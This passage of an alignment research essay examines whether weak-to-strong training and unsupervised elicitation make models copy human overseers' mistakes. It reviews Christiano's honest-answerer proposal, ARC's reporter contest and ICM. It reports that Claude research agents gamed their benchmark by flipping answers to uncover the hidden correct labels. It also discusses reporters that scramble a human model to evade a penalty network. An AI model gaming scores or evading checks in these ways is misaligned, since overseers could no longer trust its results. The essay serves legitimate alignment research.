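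In all of these experiments, the other person is a character, not the labeller. Bob's errors follow simple rules, and Claude wrote the answers used to train the historical figures. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing whether models imitate the labeller, because it uses real people's labels on a task where pretrained models are much better than people. The task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. Prompting the models with people's labels failed to bring out the models' full ability. But the models may have been confused by the errors in the labels without copying them, and the result may not hold for fine-tuning.

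To show that a student gives its human labellers' answers even when it represents the correct ones, researchers would have to test it on questions the labellers got wrong. The student would have to repeat the labellers' answers more often than a copy trained on correct labels does, and a probe trained on easy questions would have to recover the correct answers from the student's internal activity. Burns and colleagues found half of this pattern. Probes of their students' internal activity recovered more correct answers than the students gave. But the students' labels came from small models rather than humans, and the gap between the probes' answers and the students' may have had other causes.

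## Whether the experiments or the training can be corrected

Burns and colleagues left later researchers to fix imitation saliency or show that it does little harm. If the only problem is that small supervisors are hard to copy, researchers can change the supervisor or measure copying directly. If human overseers are easy to copy, developers also need a training method that does not lead models to imitate them.

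### Familiarizing the student with its supervisor

The most direct correction is to train the student to predict its supervisor's answers, as pretraining has already trained it to predict what people write. Before fine-tuning, researchers would continue the student's pretraining on a large collection of the small supervisor's answers to other tasks, each labeled with that model's name. Without the labels, the student might learn the wrong answers as facts, and would then do worse because it had lost knowledge rather than because it was imitating the supervisor.

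No one seems to have published an experiment that fine-tunes a student on labels from the same weak model it had already learned to imitate. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models came fairly close, since they had learned to answer like a weak model, but the labels for their later fine-tuning came from a different weak model. Researchers could repeat the fine-tuning with the first weak model's labels, which would be a harsh test because the student would start out imitating its supervisor.

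A fairer design would use two equally accurate small models, A and B, as supervisors. Researchers would show A's answers to one copy of the student and B's to another, then train each copy once on A's labels and once on B's, for four runs in total. Suppose PGR averages 0.5 when the copy has not seen the supervisor's answers before and 0.3 when it has. Each supervisor and each copy appears once in each condition, so the difference of 0.2 comes from familiarity with the supervisor.

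The result would depend on how much the student had read. If it had read too little, the experiment would still overstate how well weak-to-strong training generalizes, and if it had read too much, it would predict the small model better than any model predicts people. Researchers could stop the reading when the student predicts the small model's mistakes on new questions about as well as it predicts people's. Judging by the digital twins, that may not take much reading.

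This correction does not address pretraining leakage, because the student's pretraining data may still contain the correct answers. The supervisor would also still be a neural network, and some of its mistakes would be unlike any a person would make.

### Reporting copied mistakes

PGR does not show why a student fell short of its ceiling. Take a supervisor that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and two students that each answer 75:

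| Model | Correct where the supervisor was right (of 60) | Correct where the supervisor was wrong (of 40) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 59 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Second student | 50 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Ceiling | 58 | 32 | 1 |

The ceiling model never saw the supervisor's labels but still makes 8 of the supervisor's mistakes, so only the other 32 were avoidable. If both students also make those 8, the first has repeated 16 of the avoidable mistakes and the second only 7. The second student mostly has trouble with the task, while the first has largely learned to answer as its supervisor does and might do worse with a supervisor that was easier to predict.

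Goel and colleagues made a count of this kind, but such counts aren't standard practice. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports how often students and supervisors agree overall, and finds that they agree less when the student is larger or is trained with the confidence loss. But overall agreement combines the table's two columns, so it rises when a student improves on cases its supervisor got right and falls when the student improves on cases its supervisor got wrong.

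It can be almost impossible to tell from accuracy alone how many of its supervisor's mistakes a student has copied. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) use other datasets with correct answers to train a student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. When it predicts that it probably does, they train it on its own answer instead of the supervisor's. With GPT-2 supervising a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on yes-or-no reading questions, this raised PGR from 0.04 to 0.15. The supervisor was right 64.9% of the time and the student 68.6%, so the student could have repeated anywhere from none to 89% of the supervisor's mistakes.

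Reporting how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student copies would make experiments easier to interpret, but it would not remove the bias. With a small supervisor, the student may copy few mistakes only because it could not predict the supervisor.

### Using people as supervisors

Burns and colleagues also suggested checking whether results look similar when third-grade children supervise the strongest models. This would replace the weak model with real people, on a task where researchers still know the answers. Beginners could similarly label chess puzzles, or novice programmers could judge code that a computer then tests.

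The comparison needs three sets of labels with the same number of errors: one from people, one from a small model, and one with random errors. The random set shows how much the student gains when the errors have no pattern to copy. If people's labels give a much lower PGR than the small model's, the difference is a direct estimate of how far the usual experiments overstate generalization.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* has the closest existing data, from the task of telling which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five people were right on 60% of the test questions, while a model trained on correct labels was right on about 80%. But the 48 human labels in the model's prompt were only 53.8% accurate. Those 48 labels are worth about a third of one correct label by the rule for random errors given earlier, so the model's poor result with them is almost no evidence about copying.

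Using children as supervisors would also make the test too easy in one respect. Adults have written many corrections of children's mistakes, so a pretrained model has read the right answers as well as the wrong ones. No one has written such corrections for work beyond human ability. A harder test would use questions that a computer has settled and that most experts had expected to turn out differently, provided the answers were published after the student's pretraining. Children probably also make careless errors, so researchers should ask them some questions twice to see how many of their errors are careless.

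### What the automated search for methods proves

Claude agents reached a PGR of 0.97 with a half-billion-parameter Qwen chat model as the supervisor and a four-billion-parameter Qwen base model as the student. The supervisor was probably hard to copy. Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents its own workspace and a different, rather vague research direction, and let them share findings and code. Agents without assigned directions soon settled on a few ideas, such as training a model on its own answers, and ended with lower scores. The whole search cost about $18,000.

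The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, none of which Wen and colleagues had predicted. One way was to change a single answer and check whether PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, and in coding, they ran the programs.

Even without cheating, several of the methods rely on the supervisor being unfamiliar to the student. One of them, which reached 0.75, keeps half of the training examples, favouring weak labels that a simple classifier can predict from the student's internal activity and labels shared by similar examples. When the supervisor is a small network, this is a sensible way to find correct labels, because the student represents the task better than it represents the supervisor's quirks. But a common human misconception would also be easy to predict from the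 student's activity, and people would apply it to similar examples. The filter could then keep the misconceptions and throw out some of the correct labels.

The method that reached 0.93 has a similar weakness. It trains a CCS probe on the student and gives more weight to examples on which the probe and the supervisor agree. Farquhar and colleagues' probes sometimes found a character's opinion instead of the truth. If a probe found the overseer's opinion, it would agree with the overseer's mistakes, and the method would give those mistakes more weight. A third method, which reached 0.78, estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong and uses the student's initial judgment instead. That works only if the student's initial judgment doesn't share the supervisor's errors.

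The choice of task also matters. On chat preferences, the correct answers are largely people's own choices between replies, so a student that simulated a typical human rater would score near the ceiling. The score of 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence in this respect, because mathematical answers do not depend on what raters like.

A high PGR with a supervisor that is hard to copy shows that the student had the ability and that the method could bring it out despite that supervisor's errors. It is little evidence about whether the method also works with human overseers, since we would expect such a score either way. But the agents' search for methods is easy to redirect, and Anthropic puts the cost at $22 for each hour of an agent's work. Researchers could add a supervisor whose answers the student had already studied, and reward the agents only for methods that work with both supervisors.

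### Making the honest answerer pay for itself

Changing the experiments can reveal imitation but not prevent it. Christiano's 2021 proposal, in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, changes the training to try to remove the simplicity advantage of the instrumental policy, which predicts what people would answer. A network that predicts people has to learn how they use words, and an honest answerer needs much the same knowledge to put facts into words. Christiano wanted the network to learn this once, in the honest answerer, so that it would have less left to learn about people.

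The network would have two outputs that share a world model, one that answers honestly and one that predicts the human answer. The first stage of training determines both outputs and the part of the world model unrelated to how people answer questions. The second stage determines the rest of the world model, but is restricted to versions in which the two outputs agree on a set of carefully labelled questions. If a fraction $p$ of all versions meet this condition, specifying one of them takes $\log_2(1/p)$ fewer bits than it would without the restriction.

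In Christiano's example, the world model takes $N$ bits (a trillion), the honest output 10,000 and the human-predicting output 1,000. Suppose only one random model of people in $2^{10{,}000}$ would use words correctly. Requiring agreement then saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

$$\left(\tfrac{N}{2} + 11{,}000\right) + \left(\tfrac{N}{2} - 10{,}000\right) = N + 1{,}000.$$

A network that only predicts people costs the same. The honest output has paid for itself by narrowing down what people could be like.

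This makes the two policies equally simple but does not favour honesty. Christiano would therefore add questions that ordinary labellers get wrong but a slower process, such as comparing many people's accounts with camera footage, gets right. A predictor of ordinary labellers would fail on these questions, but a predictor of the slower process would not, so the proposal also needs that process to be harder to describe than an ordinary labeller. Christiano thought almost none of the details were likely to hold up.

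The discount also requires the network to learn about people after its honest output is in place. An ordinary pretrained model has learned about people before anyone asks it to answer questions, so developers would have to change pretraining, not just fine-tuning.

### Hubinger's objections

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, worked through the proposal with Christiano in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He first asked whether honest answering needs a discount at all, since it could reuse what the network's model of people already contains about language. He thought this plausible, but saw two ways it could fail. If the network models people neuron by neuron, the meanings of words may be hard to extract. If it models them at a higher level, biases included, the simplest way to reuse that model may copy their mistakes too. A language model is probably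 closer to the second case, because it has learned people's errors along with their vocabulary.

The proposal's main weakness is that the condition in the second stage need not be agreement between an honest answer and a predicted one, so a network can use the discount for something other than honesty. A network that only predicts people could instead require its world model to be logically consistent, or to predict one half of each training video from the other half. Either condition might save far more than 10,000 bits, because it narrows down the whole world model. An honest network could impose the same condition as well as agreement. But agreement may then save few additional bits, since a world model that predicts the training data well must already describe how people speak. In that case, the honest output would take more bits to specify than it saves.

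Hubinger tried to prevent this by requiring agreement on every possible input instead of only those in the training data. People cannot answer every question, so the rule needs an exception for questions they wouldn't understand. That exception creates what he called the "rocks for brains" problem, where a network can satisfy the rule by describing people who understand nothing, so that agreement is never required. Such people are very easy to describe, so the discount disappears. He considered this basically fatal to the revised proposal, much as the use of training data was to the original.

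A network could also describe people who never bring about complicated situations. For example, nobody in the training data lives to be a million years old, so the network could save bits by describing people who would always choose not to. Hubinger found a partial fix for this and suggested replacing the test of understanding with a fixed set of questions about basic facts.

These objections assume that training selects the simplest description, as does the argument from simplicity that the proposal was meant to answer, so they don't prove that a practical version would fail. But no version withstood theoretical analysis, and neither researcher tried to train one.

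### Making a reporter useless for predicting people

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would produce a direct translator, and received 197 proposals. Some contestants suggested penalizing a reporter if it would help someone predict what people believe, because a human simulator has to contain much of what that prediction requires, while a direct translator might not.

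Developers could apply the penalty by training a second network to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and penalizing the reporter when the second network succeeds. The second network must predict behaviour other than the answers in the training set, because a good reporter gives those answers too. It could predict people's guesses about questions they are unsure of, or how confident they say they are.

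ARC's counterexample is a human simulator whose model of people is scrambled. Programmers can scramble a program so that it still runs but its parts are hard to reuse, and a reporter's model of people could in principle be scrambled in the same way. Unscrambling that model would be harder for the second network than learning to predict people from scratch, so the reporter would avoid the penalty. If translation is complicated enough, even a scrambled simulator is simpler than a translator. For the same reason, blocking access to the predictor's existing model of people would not be enough, since a reporter can learn its own.

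These counterexamples rule out the guarantee that ARC wanted. They matter less if the aim is to remove the advantage that pretraining gives to imitation. If a student has too few labels to build a model of people or scramble an existing one, a penalty that blocked reuse would put it in roughly the position it has with a small supervisor, and weak-to-strong results would become a better guide. But a very slight disguise may fool the second network, and a student could quickly learn one.

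Two other proposals from the contest resemble common hopes about training. One would start with a small predictor and an honest reporter, then enlarge the predictor gradually so that the reporter needed only a small change at each step to stay honest. ARC replied that a growing predictor may adopt an entirely new way of representing the world. The reporter would then need a new translation, and adding a human simulator could be easier than learning one.

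The other approach would be to train the model on the judgments of increasingly careful overseers, in the hope that it extrapolates to the truth. The model might instead learn to predict an overseer somewhat more careful than any in the data, and that overseer could still be fooled. Christiano's slower labelling process has the same limitation.

### Training without human labels

A student cannot copy an overseer's labels if it never sees any. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduces *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), in which a pretrained model labels the data itself and then trains on the result. ICM looks for a set of labels with a high score on

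$$\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - \text{number of contradictions},$$

where $y_i$ is the label for example $x_i$ and $P$ is the pretrained model's probability. The first term, *mutual predictability*, is high when the model can infer each label from the rest. The second penalizes contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct. The weight $\alpha$ usually starts at 50.

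The search begins with eight random labels. At each step, the model labels a new example or relabels an old one, and the algorithm repairs any contradictions. The algorithm keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

Llama models trained on these labels did almost as well as those trained on correct ones, scoring 90.9% against 92.0% on TruthfulQA and 77.0% against 78.1% on checking mathematics. When choosing the better of two chat replies, they scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on one person's label per question. The researchers also used a version of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics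 and coding. Another reward model scored both assistants, so this comparison may miss answers that are wrong but appeal to people.

The TruthfulQA result is some of the best evidence for the optimistic view. Labels based on the popular misconceptions would also have been fairly coherent, but with the larger Llama model, ICM settled on the true labels. However, written corrections to these misconceptions are widely available, so the experiment does not show what ICM would do when only the misconception is widely available.

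ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model. An experiment showed this with pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than chance.

### When something is more salient than the truth

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test datasets make such methods look better than they are, because nothing in them is more salient than the truth. They tested the methods on mathematics problems with a professor's opinion added, and on online comments that could be toxic, sexually explicit, both or neither. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, nearly every method gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. The only exception was a method that repeatedly prompts the model with its own earlier labels.

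They also tested data in which one label is rare, as it would be for a developer looking for occasional sabotage. The methods had to score sequences of computer commands, ranking safe ones above malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one more than 75% of the time. A probe trained on correct labels for an unrelated, easy task (comparing the sizes of numbers) did so 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 67% with the 8-billion-parameter one.

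Some questions have no correct answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics questions with political value judgments, the methods were about as confident on the value judgments as on the mathematics. Combining many probes, or unsupervised training with labels for easy questions, helped in some cases but not reliably.

They did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and their models were small by 2026 standards. But their most worrying point doesn't depend on model size. Developers would use unsupervised methods where they have no correct answers to check against, so they might not notice if a method found something other than the truth.

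### Truth and consistent opinion

Checking for consistency can rule out some human opinions, because people contradict themselves. If someone prefers plan A to B, B to C, and C to A, a student that copies all three judgments will fail the check. But people can be wrong without contradicting themselves. The five people who judged the blog posts were perfectly consistent but wrong on 40% of the test questions. In the SmartVault, an owner who has been fooled believes that the diamond is on its pedestal, the camera works and no thief came in, and these beliefs are as consistent with each other as the true ones are.

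Simple logical rules also do little to narrow down the labels. If 100 questions each have two possible answers and the only rule is that exactly one is correct, $2^{100}$ sets of labels obey it. ICM therefore depends mostly on mutual predictability, which measures how confidently the model predicts each label from the others. Suppose the model gives each label an average probability of 0.90 when the labels are true, and 0.95 when they are what a certain kind of person believes. Over 100 questions, the sums of natural logarithms are about −10.5 and −5.1, so ICM scores the person's beliefs higher than the truth, and would do the reverse if the probabilities were swapped.

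Asking several models doesn't solve the problem if they could all have learned the same opinion. ARC rejected a proposal to train many reporters and keep those that agree, because human simulators might agree with one another more than direct translators do.

Li and Cai show why agreement among supervisors has the same limit. Suppose three overseers estimate that a job will take 13, 14 and 15 days. Their estimates differ by the same amounts whether the job really takes 14 days or 10, so comparing them can't reveal an error they all share.

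A few correct answers can reveal the shared error. For the linear students that Li and Cai analyse, the number needed to choose the best mixture of supervisors depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, which is at most four for five supervisors. It does not grow with the number of features the student has. The correct answers must come from the same kind of questions the student will face. People can get some of these answers by waiting to see what happens or by paying for a long investigation. Questions chosen because people already answer them well would not reveal the error, since a student that copies people also gets those right.
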